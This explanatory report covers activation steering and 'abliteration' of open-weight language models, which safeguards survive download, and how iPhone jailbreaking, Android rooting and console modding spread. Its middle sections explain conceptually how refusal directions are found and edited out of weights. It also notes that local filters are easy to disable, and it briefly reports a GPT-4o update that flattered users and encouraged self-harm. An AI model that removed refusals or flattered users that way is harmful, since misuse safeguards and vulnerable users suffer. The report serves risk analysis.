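# Steering tools for open-weight AI models, and what device modding predicts about safeguards on locally run models

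## What is a steering tool, and which safeguards does a downloaded model keep?

A steering tool is software that changes how an AI language model behaves by altering the numbers the model computes while it runs. Users can't directly access those numbers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on their developers' servers, so steering tools work on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Steering began as a research technique and is now available in software that hobbyists use to run models on their own computers. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that people without deep expertise can now make a related edit, which removes a model's trained refusals. Makers of game consoles and phones have long dealt with customers who alter what they bought, and their experience is a possible precedent for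 safeguards on downloaded models.

### Weights, activations and steering

A language model consists mostly of weights, numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Michigan Public likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two open-weight models has about 117 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file, roughly the size of a big video game. It fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 GB.

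Developers who publish weights usually keep back the training data and code, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "open-weight" rather than the looser "open source". According to the report, these releases let researchers study a model from the inside, small organisations adapt it to a neglected language or a specialised job, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. The report put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones.

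A locally run model is one that runs on hardware its user controls, with no developer's server in between. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own, and many users reach open-weight models through a company that hosts them. But desktop computers can now run a wider range of models than before. In May 2026, the programmer antirez, best known for the database Redis, released DwarfStar 4, a program with built-in steering. It runs one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on a computer with 96 or 128 GB of memory. He wrote that this was the first time he had used a local model for serious work he would normally give to Claude or GPT.

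A model's weights stay the same from one question to the next, but its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text, change with every text. The larger gpt-oss model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through 36 layers. Each layer updates a list of 2,880 numbers for that token, which makes about 100,000 numbers per token across all the layers, not counting the intermediate results inside each one. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable properties of the answer, such as its format, language or length.

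One harmless use of steering is to shorten a model's answers. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, compared a model's activations on requests with and without an instruction to be brief, then added the difference to its activations, at various strengths, while it answered new requests. One request asked Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, for a film plot with a dream, a fist fight and a superpower, without specifying a length. Phi-3 wrote 324 words unsteered, 81 words at a strength of 20, and a single 23-word sentence at a strength of 40 that still included all three elements. In a few cases elsewhere in the study, steered models repeated themselves or produced nonsense.

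A steering tool packages this procedure so that the user does not have to build it. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a free IBM library in which a programmer picks a method, supplies pairs of contrasting examples and sets the strength. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) also includes ready-made adjustments for eight areas of application and an interactive demonstration. Miehling and colleagues use "steering" for anything from rewording a prompt to retraining, but the word more commonly has a narrower sense, a change to activations while the model runs. They also distinguish changes to activations, which last only as long as the software keeps applying them, from changes to the weights, which produce a different model. The owner can save that model as a file and share it.

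A user who wants shorter answers can ask for them in the prompt and doesn't need a steering tool. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* (2026), the blogger Goedecke likes the idea of a panel of sliders for traits such as brevity, but concedes that prompting works better for most basic uses of steering. Readers, including antirez, pointed out that steering can change some trained-in behaviour that prompting cannot, most notably refusals, and he added this exception to the post.

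### What protects a hosted model

A hosted model runs on a company's server, and users can only send it inputs and receive its outputs. The model's refusals are one of several safeguards. The company can also filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and ban abusers, and update or withdraw the model. Downloading the weights affects some of these safeguards much more than others.

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals. After a model's initial training on bulk text, developers train it further to decline certain requests, and this changes the weights, which are what users download. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of content, and an unmodified download follows OpenAI's policies by default. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer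 Z.AI, that after release "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply".

A downloaded model keeps the gaps in its knowledge as well as the refusals it learned in training, so the previous claim is a little too strong, even by the framework's own account. OpenAI, for example, filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the gpt-oss training data. Tse and colleagues rate this kind of filtering as one of the most durable defences because users can't reactivate a capability the model never learned, although they can still give it the missing information.

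A downloaded model keeps its refusals, but the user also gains the access needed to change them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that users can alter a model's weights and internal states only when the weights are open.

A downloaded model does not keep the filters that run on the company's server. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads the request before the main model does, or the answer before the user does, and blocks what it recognises as harmful. It works because every request has to pass through the company's server. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters as valuable to release alongside an open-weight model but trivial for its users to disable. Mistral, for example, released Shieldstral, which screens text and images against rules written in plain language, according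 to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026). But whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) says detachable safeguards still help prevent accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and save work for companies that build products on the model. OpenAI tells such companies that they may have to add their own safeguards to match those in its hosted products.

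A downloaded model loses account monitoring completely. On a hosted service, the company can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse in their requests, and slow or block their access. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, lists what is missing when someone runs a model on private hardware: the account, the logs, the content filter, the terms of service and any provider able to withdraw access. The machine does not need an internet connection either.

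This loss also makes it harder to learn what people do with these models. Tse and colleagues point out that developers cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source or see when someone has altered a model. Outside researchers can do little better. Evidence on use therefore has to come from indirect signs, such as download counts, forum posts and court cases, and will always be thinner than what a hosted service could compile from its own logs.

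Updates are the safeguard people most easily overlook, because a hosted service applies them out of sight. Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. A few months later it released gpt-oss-120b, which has since drawn over three million downloads a month from the model-hosting site Hugging Face. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

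Safeguards on hosted models can be bypassed too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of all-purpose ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tse and colleagues note that customers who pay to fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own data) can also override its refusals. But a company that learns of the problem can patch a hosted model for everyone at once, which it can't do for copies people have downloaded.

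Any company that hosts an open-weight model can still put safeguards around it. Z.AI, for example, gives its weights away but can add filters and account checks to its own hosted service. Which safeguards apply to a user therefore depends on who controls the machine the model runs on.

### A released copy stays released

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a host has over a model, from rate limits to discontinuing it, and notes that none of them applies to a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can alter it, compress it for cheaper hardware, connect it to other software and redistribute the result, all without the developer's knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to revoke access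 as one of five properties that distinguish downloadable models. OpenAI says of its own release that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

These sources come from developers, governments and critics of open release. They agree because the point follows from the user having the model file, and so hardly needs an experiment.

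The sources differ more on how much can still be done. Hosting sites can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but notes that motivated ones can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute also expects that halting downloads would slow a model's spread, and it suggests that developers make a harmful model obsolete sooner by releasing a safer replacement. This last idea deserves more attention than it usually gets. An old copy keeps working indefinitely but does not improve by itself, and people who want the best available model will mostly move on to the next release, so it matters a good deal what that release is.

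A company that publishes weights therefore has to make every decision about safeguards before the release, when it can only guess what strangers will do to the weights. If it hosted the model instead, it could watch how people used it and correct the safeguards after release.

### Why compare models with modded devices

Makers of consoles and phones sell locked devices, which run only software the maker has approved. Modding means altering such a device, or its software, in ways the maker did not intend or allow. Jailbreaking is modding that removes the maker's software restrictions, and homebrew is unofficial software that users write for a locked device. (AI researchers also use "jailbreak" for a prompt that gets a model past its refusals, but such a prompt does not alter the model.) The lock often depends on a root of trust, a secret or check built into the hardware that lets the device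 reject unauthorised software. However good the lock is, the owner has the device at home and can take it apart at leisure. Developers of open-weight models have the same problem because users have their own copies of the model.

Device modding is only a possible guide to how safeguards on local models will fare. A file of weights has no root of trust, so an ordinary computer will run an altered copy as readily as the original. A local model also doesn't need online services, whereas a console maker can exclude a modified machine from its services. Since console makers had the easier job, a measure that failed for them will probably fail for models too, but one that worked may have relied on something a downloaded model lacks.

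With that caution, the modding record can help answer three questions about steering tools. The first is how they spread from the few people who can build them to the many who would use them. Tse and colleagues expect ordinary users to skip the difficult part and download a model that somebody more skilled has already altered. The second is whether people then use the tools to remove refusals or mainly to make changes no developer would mind, such as to tone or length. The third is which responses work once filters, bans and patches no longer reach a downloaded copy.

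## How do steering and refusal removal work, and what do they do to the model?

A steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of text that differ in one respect, such as cheerful and gloomy sentences. Steering software adds the vector to the model's activations at a chosen strength, and a negative strength pushes the model the other way. Stolfo and colleagues added a steering vector to shorten Phi-3's answers.

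Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, and its activations average (6, 4) on cheerful sentences and (1, 4) on gloomy ones. The difference is (5, 0), and scaling it to length one gives the direction (1, 0). Adding twice this direction to a new activation, (3, 4), gives (5, 4). Removing the direction from (3, 4) means subtracting the amount of it in the activation, here 3, which leaves (0, 4). If x is the activation, r the direction and α the strength, adding gives x + αr and removing gives x − (x·r)r, where x·r is the amount of r in x.

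Adding a direction shifts every activation by the same amount. Removing it sets every activation's value along that direction to zero, so (3, 4) and (−7, 4) both become (0, 4), and the model can no longer use that direction to tell texts apart. Neither operation changes the second number. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a direction usually involves many of them, so a change meant for one property can disturb others.

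The same added vector disturbs a small activation proportionally more than a large one, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measures steering strength as the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the model's activations. For example, the activation (3, 4) has length 5, so adding a vector of length 2 is a 40% disturbance.

### Refusal and the single direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this method to refusals in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (June 2024). For each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, they averaged the activations on harmful and on harmless requests, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced these refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless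 requests too. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

Adding the same direction makes the model fluently refuse questions about yoga. This makes the removal result convincing, because damage to the model could explain why removing the direction stops refusals, but not why adding it produces them.

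The edit worked less consistently on Meta's Llama 2 models. It got past refusal in a majority of test requests when the models ran without their default standing instructions, but in fewer than a quarter when they ran with them. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and said they did not know what the direction represented. It might represent "harm" or "danger" and lead to refusal only indirectly.

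Later studies have made the single direction look too simple. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, from declining to help with a crime to asking for missing details. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and typically got 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 had almost the same effect on how often a model refused, and changed mainly the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction took away most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. (Most users would want that anyway.)

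*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions. In the two-number model, this would be as if (1, 0), (0, 1) and every blend of the two controlled refusal. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computed one refusal direction from the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning, and the two had little in common. Zhao and colleagues, cited in *Minionese* (2026), found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A prompt can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

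A single direction explains poorly how a model refuses, but steering along it still works well for making the model refuse more or less. Someone who only wants to alter a model doesn't need to understand how it refuses.

### Making the change permanent

Steering software has to reapply its change every time the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed how to remove a direction once, by editing the weights.

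Each layer of a model uses its weights to compute a result, which it adds to the activation. Suppose a layer in the two-number model is about to add (2, 1). The steering software could change the first number to zero, leaving (0, 1). Alternatively, someone could set the weights that produce the first number to zero, and the layer would then compute (0, 1) itself. Doing this to every part of the model that adds to the activation keeps the direction from ever appearing. Both methods give identical outputs, but editing the weights produces an ordinary model file that runs without steering software.

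Abliteration is the common name for removing a model's refusals by editing the weights that carry the refusal signal, without ordinary retraining. Earlier methods of undoing safety training fine-tuned the model on examples of harmful answers. Abliteration needs only the requests, without example answers, and Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computing costs less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights.

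The programmer antirez argued, in a reply that Goedecke added to his post, that editing a model's weights can damage its abilities more than steering does, because a user can switch steering on only when it is needed. The two changes are mathematically equivalent while both are active, but an edited file applies the change to every request, including the ones the model would have answered anyway.

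### Does steering beat a prompt?

Goedecke prefers prompting for most basic uses because a prompt also changes a model's activations, and choosing words gives finer control over them than adding a vector does. Steering would then be useful only where a user can't get the desired result by asking, or where asking would take too much text. He considers using it to increase intelligence, since telling a current model that it is an expert no longer improves its answers, and to add familiarity with a particular codebase, which takes up a lot of room in a prompt. He expects both to fail, because finding a vector for anything so complicated would be about as hard as training a better model. AI companies have even less use for steering, since they can train in whatever behaviour they want.

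The best-known comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), supports him. It tested how well different methods could make two Gemma 2 models work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated requests. Methods that learn from examples were given 144 examples per concept. The researchers used half of the test requests to choose the best strength for each steering method and the other half to score it. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, addressing the request and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any of them scores zero overall.

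| Method | What it does | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts an instruction before the request | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small change to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts one average from another, as described above | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Takes a vector from a catalogue of features that a second model has found in the activations | 0.165 |

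Wu and colleagues count LoReFT and LoRA as fine-tuning, although LoReFT could equally be called steering. The plain steering vector, the simplest kind to build, scored about a quarter as high as a prompt. The gap was wider on the larger model, because prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the model with 2 billion weights to about 1.07 on the one with 9 billion, while the plain vector's score barely changed. Presumably the larger model was better at following instructions, which helps prompting but not a steering vector.

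Some of the gap has since closed. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders. By choosing and labelling the features more carefully, they came close to the LoRA score but still fell short of prompting. They add that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable in research, but the same training gives users a reason to choose prompting over steering. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, narrowed the gap substantially with a better way of training the vectors. When the aim was to keep a concept out of the answers, their method also withstood adversarial prompts that defeated a written instruction.

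*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the better scores came with side effects, comparing 23 methods on 15 measures, including maths, general knowledge, social bias and truthfulness. Several steering methods beat prompting at getting the concept into the answer, but all of these had more side effects overall than prompting did. The paper used the same two Gemma 2 models from 2024 as AxBench, so the two results are less independent than they look.

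Steering did better on a different task. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries in 13 models with up to 70 billion weights. Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models and about the same in large ones. Prompting barely affected text quality, and combining the two at moderate strength worked best. The case against steering is therefore strongest for tasks like those in AxBench, and weaker for adjusting tone or reading level in a small model.

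### Why refusal is an exception

The prompting argument depends on the model following the prompt. Developers have trained models to refuse some prompts, which is the exception Goedecke conceded. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, models that had refused almost all harmful requests answered those same requests once the refusal direction was removed.

The exception does not cover everything that training instils. Braun and colleagues could hardly get safety-trained models to write toxic summaries by steering alone. High steering strengths produced toxicity, but the text often broke down into loops of abusive words. Raj reduced refusal in free text only modestly, from an average score of 2.62 to 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering the other way should have raised the score but lowered it slightly, to 2.51. Raj had limited the steering strength to protect the models' other abilities, which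 probably explains part of this.

If a prompt can control tone and length well enough, the people who bother to steer a model may disproportionately be those who want something a prompt can't get them. Refusal removal is the clearest example so far.

### Unreliability and side effects

A steering vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs, or the opposite of the intended effect. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours of a Llama 2 model and found that steering worked more reliably when the example pairs all differed in roughly the same direction. If one pair in the two-number model differs by (2, 0) and another by (0, 2), their average difference is (1, 1), which matches neither. Braun concludes that a single straight line is too simple a description of many behaviours. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025)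 also found large differences between behaviours, and judges steering effective for mood but unreliable for holding a model to facts or to an identity.

Changing one behaviour also tends to change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the rest in three open-weight models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, strengthening behaviour A could strengthen B even though strengthening B weakened A. Similarity in direction between the steering vectors explained at most 23% of the effects, but the study forecast many of them by other means before any steering took place.

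Raj's experiment shows how easily a user could miss the damage. Raj steered seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, choosing each steering strength so that scores on three standard tests of knowledge and common sense would drop by no more than three percentage points. On school-level maths problems that were not used to choose the strengths, the models' accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. The maths test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But a hobbyist who turns up a slider and likes the tone of the reply still has no easy way of noticing that the model has become worse at arithmetic.

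Stronger steering does more damage to a model's output. In the summaries that Braun and colleagues studied, strong steering first made the models invent facts that suited the target, such as good news in a summary steered towards cheerfulness, and then made them repeat words. Larger models tolerated stronger steering. The language of the request also matters. Yang and colleagues built their interventions from English examples and tested them on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect mostly carried over, but for 11 of 13 methods the answers strayed further from the request than they had in English.

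### A willing model can still answer badly

Refusal removal changes which requests a model will answer. It adds no knowledge and can make the model less capable, though estimates of how much vary.

Arditi and colleagues found that the largest edited model of each family scored within 1.5 points of the original on tests of knowledge, science and maths. Only scores on a test of truthfulness fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes come close to topics that models refuse. Young (2026) found in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that newer models were not uniformly harder to edit than older ones. Across 42 edited models, the average change on five ability tests ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9.

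Reasoning models seem to lose more capability than other models when refusal is removed. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested four of them on competition maths, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning puzzles. With two exceptions, scores fell after the edit, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. The study suggests that the refusal direction overlaps with whatever the models use for reasoning. A small disturbance may also have more chances to cause a mistake in a long chain of reasoning, though none of these studies tested this.

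These tasks are all harmless, so they don't show how well an edited model carries out a harmful request. Researchers often measure refusal by searching answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but an answer without these phrases can still be evasive or useless. Young found that phrase counts differed from an automatic judge's verdicts by about 7 percentage points for a typical model. Even answers that the judge didn't class as refusals may not have given the requester what they wanted. In Young's main experiment, a second classifier rated only about three quarters of them as harmful.

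The most direct evidence on how refusal removal affects competence comes from earlier studies that Young reviews. In one, removing a refusal direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, edited coding models agreed to insert security flaws into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

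A low refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an edited model is. The original model's abilities matter more, and they increase as stronger open-weight models are released, even if the edit stays the same.

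## How did modding of consoles, phones and firmware spread to ordinary users?

Modding usually spread in the same stages. An expert found a flaw in a device's lock, and somebody turned the discovery into a tool that needed no expertise. A website or unofficial store then gave people things to install. Use grew to a peak, then either shrank to a core of enthusiasts or nearly ended. iPhone modding went through all of these stages in about ten years, and it has the most useful counts of how many owners took part.

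### From 74 steps to one

Apple released the iPhone in June 2007 with no app store, no games and no choice of wallpaper. According to Vice's *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking*, a programmer found an exploitable flaw in how the phone's web browser handled one type of image, and hackers had access to the phone's software a day or two later. They would post a video as proof, such as one of an unauthorised ringtone, and then post instructions for other hackers.

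The first instructions worked only on a Mac. David Wang, a college student, wrote a version for Windows that had 74 steps but still started a craze. Then the security researcher HD Moore published a detailed analysis of the image flaw that came close to explaining how to automate the whole process. Wang used it to write the forerunner of JailbreakMe, a website that jailbroke the iPhone of anyone who visited and swiped a button. The first JailbreakMe appeared in October 2007, about four months after the iPhone went on sale. Pranksters could use it on the display phones in Apple's shops, and Apple eventually blocked the site on its shop Wi-Fi.

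Jailbreakers earned little from their work. Wang told Vice that his group, the iPhone Dev Team, relied on donations and outside jobs, and a former Apple employee recalled that the jailbreakers did it for fun and for the challenge. Whoever found a new flaw first also got the credit. Wanting credit gives people a reason to publish what they find, which affects how quickly jailbreaks spread.

A jailbroken phone was of little use without software to install. Jay Freeman's Cydia, an unofficial store, opened in February 2008, a few months before Apple's own App Store. According to The Next Web's *Cydia and Jailbreak apps* (2011), Freeman had been building tools for other programmers until Yousseff Francis, a developer from Qatar, persuaded him that the tools were useless to ordinary users without a graphical interface. Freeman reworked them and released the first version of Cydia a week later.

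Cydia listed software from repositories that other people ran, so any developer could add to it without Freeman's help. In March 2009 Freeman added a payment system, which gave developers a way to make money from jailbroken phones, and he took 30% of each sale. By 2011 every common jailbreaking method installed Cydia automatically, and it had 4.5 million weekly users. That year The Next Web put its annual revenue at $10 million and its profit after tax at only $250,000.

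### How many iPhones did people jailbreak?

The best early figure for jailbreaking comes from Flurry, whose analytics software ran inside roughly one in five apps bought from the App Store and could detect whether a phone was jailbroken. In 2010 a Flurry vice-president told Gizmodo, for its article *The Myth of iPhone App Piracy*, that under 10% of phones were jailbroken. The share fell to just above 5% each time Apple released an update, then climbed back as hackers updated their tools.

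Freeman also asked Flurry for figures, because he found it hard to decide when a copy of Cydia counted as in use. He reported a range of 6% to 12%, with the same drop after each update. The two accounts differ a little, perhaps because the share had risen by 2011. Flurry is a more reliable source than most, because it sold analytics to app developers and had less to gain than Freeman from a high number and less than Apple from a low one.

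The later figure comes from Freeman, who in January 2013 counted 22,780,029 devices that had run Cydia in the previous two months, according to iClarified's *Number of Devices Running Cydia in Past Two Months [Chart]* (2013). Business Insider's *The Latest Jailbreak Statistics Are Jaw-Dropping* described the 23 million as monthly users and compared them with the 500 million iOS devices Apple had sold, which gives slightly under 5%.

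That percentage is probably too low. Many of the 500 million devices were no longer in use by then, while Freeman counted only those still running Cydia. If a third of the devices were out of use, the share among the rest would be nearly 7%. But Freeman ran the store and had reason to favor a high count.

The number of people jailbreaking grew several times over while their share of all owners stayed flat or fell. Cydia had 4 million users in August 2009, about 10% of people with an iPhone or iPod Touch, and was on 23 million devices in 2013. Although only a small share of owners jailbroke, there were enough of them to support a store and its developers.

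### How jailbreaking declined

Google searches for jailbreaking peaked in 2012, declined slowly until 2020 and then levelled off, according to a graph in vale.rocks' *Ode to Gaolbreaking* (2026). Gizmodo had already considered jailbreaking passé in 2010. Its article reasonably pointed out that jailbreaking had become harder since 2007, that the App Store now offered most of what jailbreakers wanted, and that owners had to avoid Apple's updates and worry about ruining their phones. The decline came later than Gizmodo expected partly because a new, easy version of JailbreakMe came out around 2010, and millions of people used it.

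After the peak, users had less to gain from a jailbreak because Apple copied the most popular modifications. Freeman told Vice that people once got "killer features" that were almost the reason to own the phone, but by 2017 got only a small modification. With fewer users, developers made fewer interesting modifications, so even fewer people bothered to jailbreak, a cycle Freeman called a death spiral. The Loop's *iOS jailbreaking fading away* (2017) recorded that two of Cydia's three major default repositories closed within about a week of each other in November 2017.

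Usable flaws also became scarcer. Apple made the phone much harder to break into, and a working method became so valuable that its finder had a strong reason not to share it. When Vice visited 19-year-old Luca Todesco in December 2016, he jailbroke a new iPhone 7 in front of the reporter but had no plans to release the method, which could have been worth up to $1 million. Other leading jailbreakers had taken jobs at Apple or at security firms. In 2017 some people could still jailbreak an iPhone, but they no longer provided tools for ordinary owners.

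Two security companies provide rough measures of how far use fell. Lookout found that one in 1,000 iPhones in businesses was jailbroken (Kawamoto, *Study*, 2017). Zimperium's *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) puts the rate at one in 2,500, or 0.04%, among devices used by the company's customers. Taken at face value, Zimperium's rate is less than a hundredth of Flurry's lowest figure.

The true fall was probably smaller. Zimperium sells companies protection against jailbroken phones, and employees have good reason not to tamper with a phone their employer checks. Jailbreaking tools are also designed to evade this kind of software. But Zimperium has no motive to make jailbroken phones look rare, and no plausible correction for these biases would bring 0.04% near 5%. At 0.04%, a billion iPhones would include about 400,000 jailbroken ones.

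Owners of new iPhones now have few ways to jailbreak them. Certo's *Is Jailbreaking Still Possible in 2026?* (2026) reports that no stable public jailbreak exists for iOS 17.0.1 or later, so the last version that people can reliably jailbreak dates from September 2023. A table by the security company iVerify lists exploits that people used to customise iOS 17 and 18, but none for iOS 26. An iDownloadBlog writer who had owned jailbroken Apple devices for 15 years gave up jailbreaking before iOS 26 came out, according to the site's *Jailbreaking iPhones is officially a thing of the past*.

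Development has nevertheless continued. Zimperium tracked how often programmers made their own copies of the code behind popular modding tools, a sign that they intend to work on it. Programmers made nearly 600 new copies of Roothide, an iPhone tool, in its busiest month of late 2024. A small, active group of developers can therefore keep working on a tool after most of its users have left.

### Android: easier to change, and harder to count

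Rooting, the Android counterpart of jailbreaking, gives the owner full administrative access to the phone. The first Android phone went on sale in October 2008, and *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) cites a news report from the following month, "A Jailbreak for Google's Android". Android owners had less need for a jailbreak than iPhone owners, because Android lets people install apps from outside the official store without modifying the phone.

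Estimates of how many phones people rooted differ by a factor of more than twenty. Google scanned Android devices for harmful apps and found that about 0.25% had a non-malicious rooting app in October 2014. Lookout's figure for 2017 was 0.5%. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* gives 5.6% of active devices for the same year, citing Google's annual security review. Google's *Android Security 2017 Year In Review* (2018) counted more than 2 billion active devices, so 5.6% would be over 110 million devices.

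The sources probably disagree largely because they counted different things. A phone can stay rooted after its owner deletes the rooting app, so Google's 2014 figure misses some rooted phones. The 5.6% includes phones that malware rooted without the owner's consent, and Lookout looked at phones in businesses. None of the three figures accurately counts the people who chose to root a phone. Zimperium's 2025 figure, one in 400, equals Google's for 2014, but the two measure different things, so they don't show that rooting held steady.

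Among devices that allowed apps from outside Google's store, Google found rooting apps on 3% to 4% of those in China, compared with about 0.5% worldwide. Large Chinese companies were building rooting exploits into their own apps to offer functions that Android did not otherwise allow. Some did not tell users, so an owner could root a phone without knowing it.

Other Android owners replaced the phone's operating system. The most popular replacement was CyanogenMod, a free version of Android that volunteers maintained. It passed 1 million devices in January 2012, according to The Next Web's *Popular aftermarket Android firmware CyanogenMod hits 1 million users* (2012), and 10 million in December 2013, according to Android Police's *CyanogenMod is now installed on over 10 million Android devices* (2013). That was about 1% of Android devices. The count included only people who agreed to report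 their use, and the project removed inactive devices within 90 days, so the count may well have been too low.

Most iPhone owners who jailbroke had to put off updates, whereas many people installed CyanogenMod to get a newer version of Android. The Samsung Galaxy S, released in 2010, was the most common device in the 2013 count, with just over half a million users, and Android Police noticed many cheap phones whose makers had long since stopped updating them. Owners of these phones had no official updates to lose.

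CyanogenMod also shows how unreliable a company's own user counts can be. In 2014 and 2015 the chief executive of Cyanogen Inc., a company formed to commercialise the project, claimed 20 million users, then 50 million. Android Authority's *Inspection of Cyanogen documents casts doubt on reported usage numbers* (2016) relayed a report that internal data showed only two to three million people using the company's software each week. The lower figure left out versions from before 2015, and a weekly count will always be smaller than a 90-day count, but those differences would not explain a gap of nearly 50 million. One of the founders conceded there might have been "some embellishment by certain people".

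The company behind CyanogenMod shut down the project's servers in December 2016, and the volunteers announced a successor called LineageOS, as Fortune (2016) reported. LineageOS reached a million active installations in less than three months, according to Android Central's *Lineage OS surpasses 1 million active installs*. Cydia, by contrast, lost users while its store was still running. CyanogenMod's code was open, so the volunteers could keep using it after they lost the company, the brand and the servers.

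LineageOS has stayed small. Its developers recently said it runs on about 1.5 million devices, according to 9to5Google, which is fewer than one in a thousand of the Android devices in use. It may shrink because several manufacturers have restricted unlocking a phone's startup software, which an owner has to do before replacing the operating system. The analyst amosbbatto estimates in *The grim future for LineageOS and custom Android ROMs* that the share of the smartphone market held by brands LineageOS can run on will drop from 42.5% to 7%.

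### Consoles and routers

Console modding followed the same steps, often with a piece of hardware instead of a website. Microsoft launched the original Xbox in November 2001. Within months Andrew Huang, a graduate student at MIT, had recovered the secret code the console used to check its software by intercepting data sent between two of its chips. Small businesses were soon selling modchips, circuit boards that override a console's checks when soldered inside. Most owners couldn't solder, so they paid someone to do it. In 2003 hackers found that a doctored saved game could do much of what a modchip did without opening the case.

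The Nintendo Wii followed a similar path. Modchips were on sale a few months after its launch in November 2006, and a method that needed only a saved game followed in early 2008. Sony's PSP took less time because the earliest units, sold in Japan from December 2004, did little to block unofficial software. People were writing homebrew for them by May 2005.

The simplest tool was the flash cartridge for the Nintendo DS, which looked like an ordinary game but contained rewritable memory that the owner filled with files from a computer. Enthusiasts needed awkward adapters in 2005, but by about 2007 anyone could buy a single cartridge and plug it in. The cartridge didn't alter the console, which went back to normal when the owner took the cartridge out.

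The Switch, launched in March 2017, took longer to break. In April 2018 researchers published a flaw in the permanent startup code of its main chip that Nintendo could not repair on consoles it had already sold. Commercial modding kits followed within a few months, so even on a console with much stronger security than the Wii's, packaging the flaw for ordinary users took far less time than finding it.

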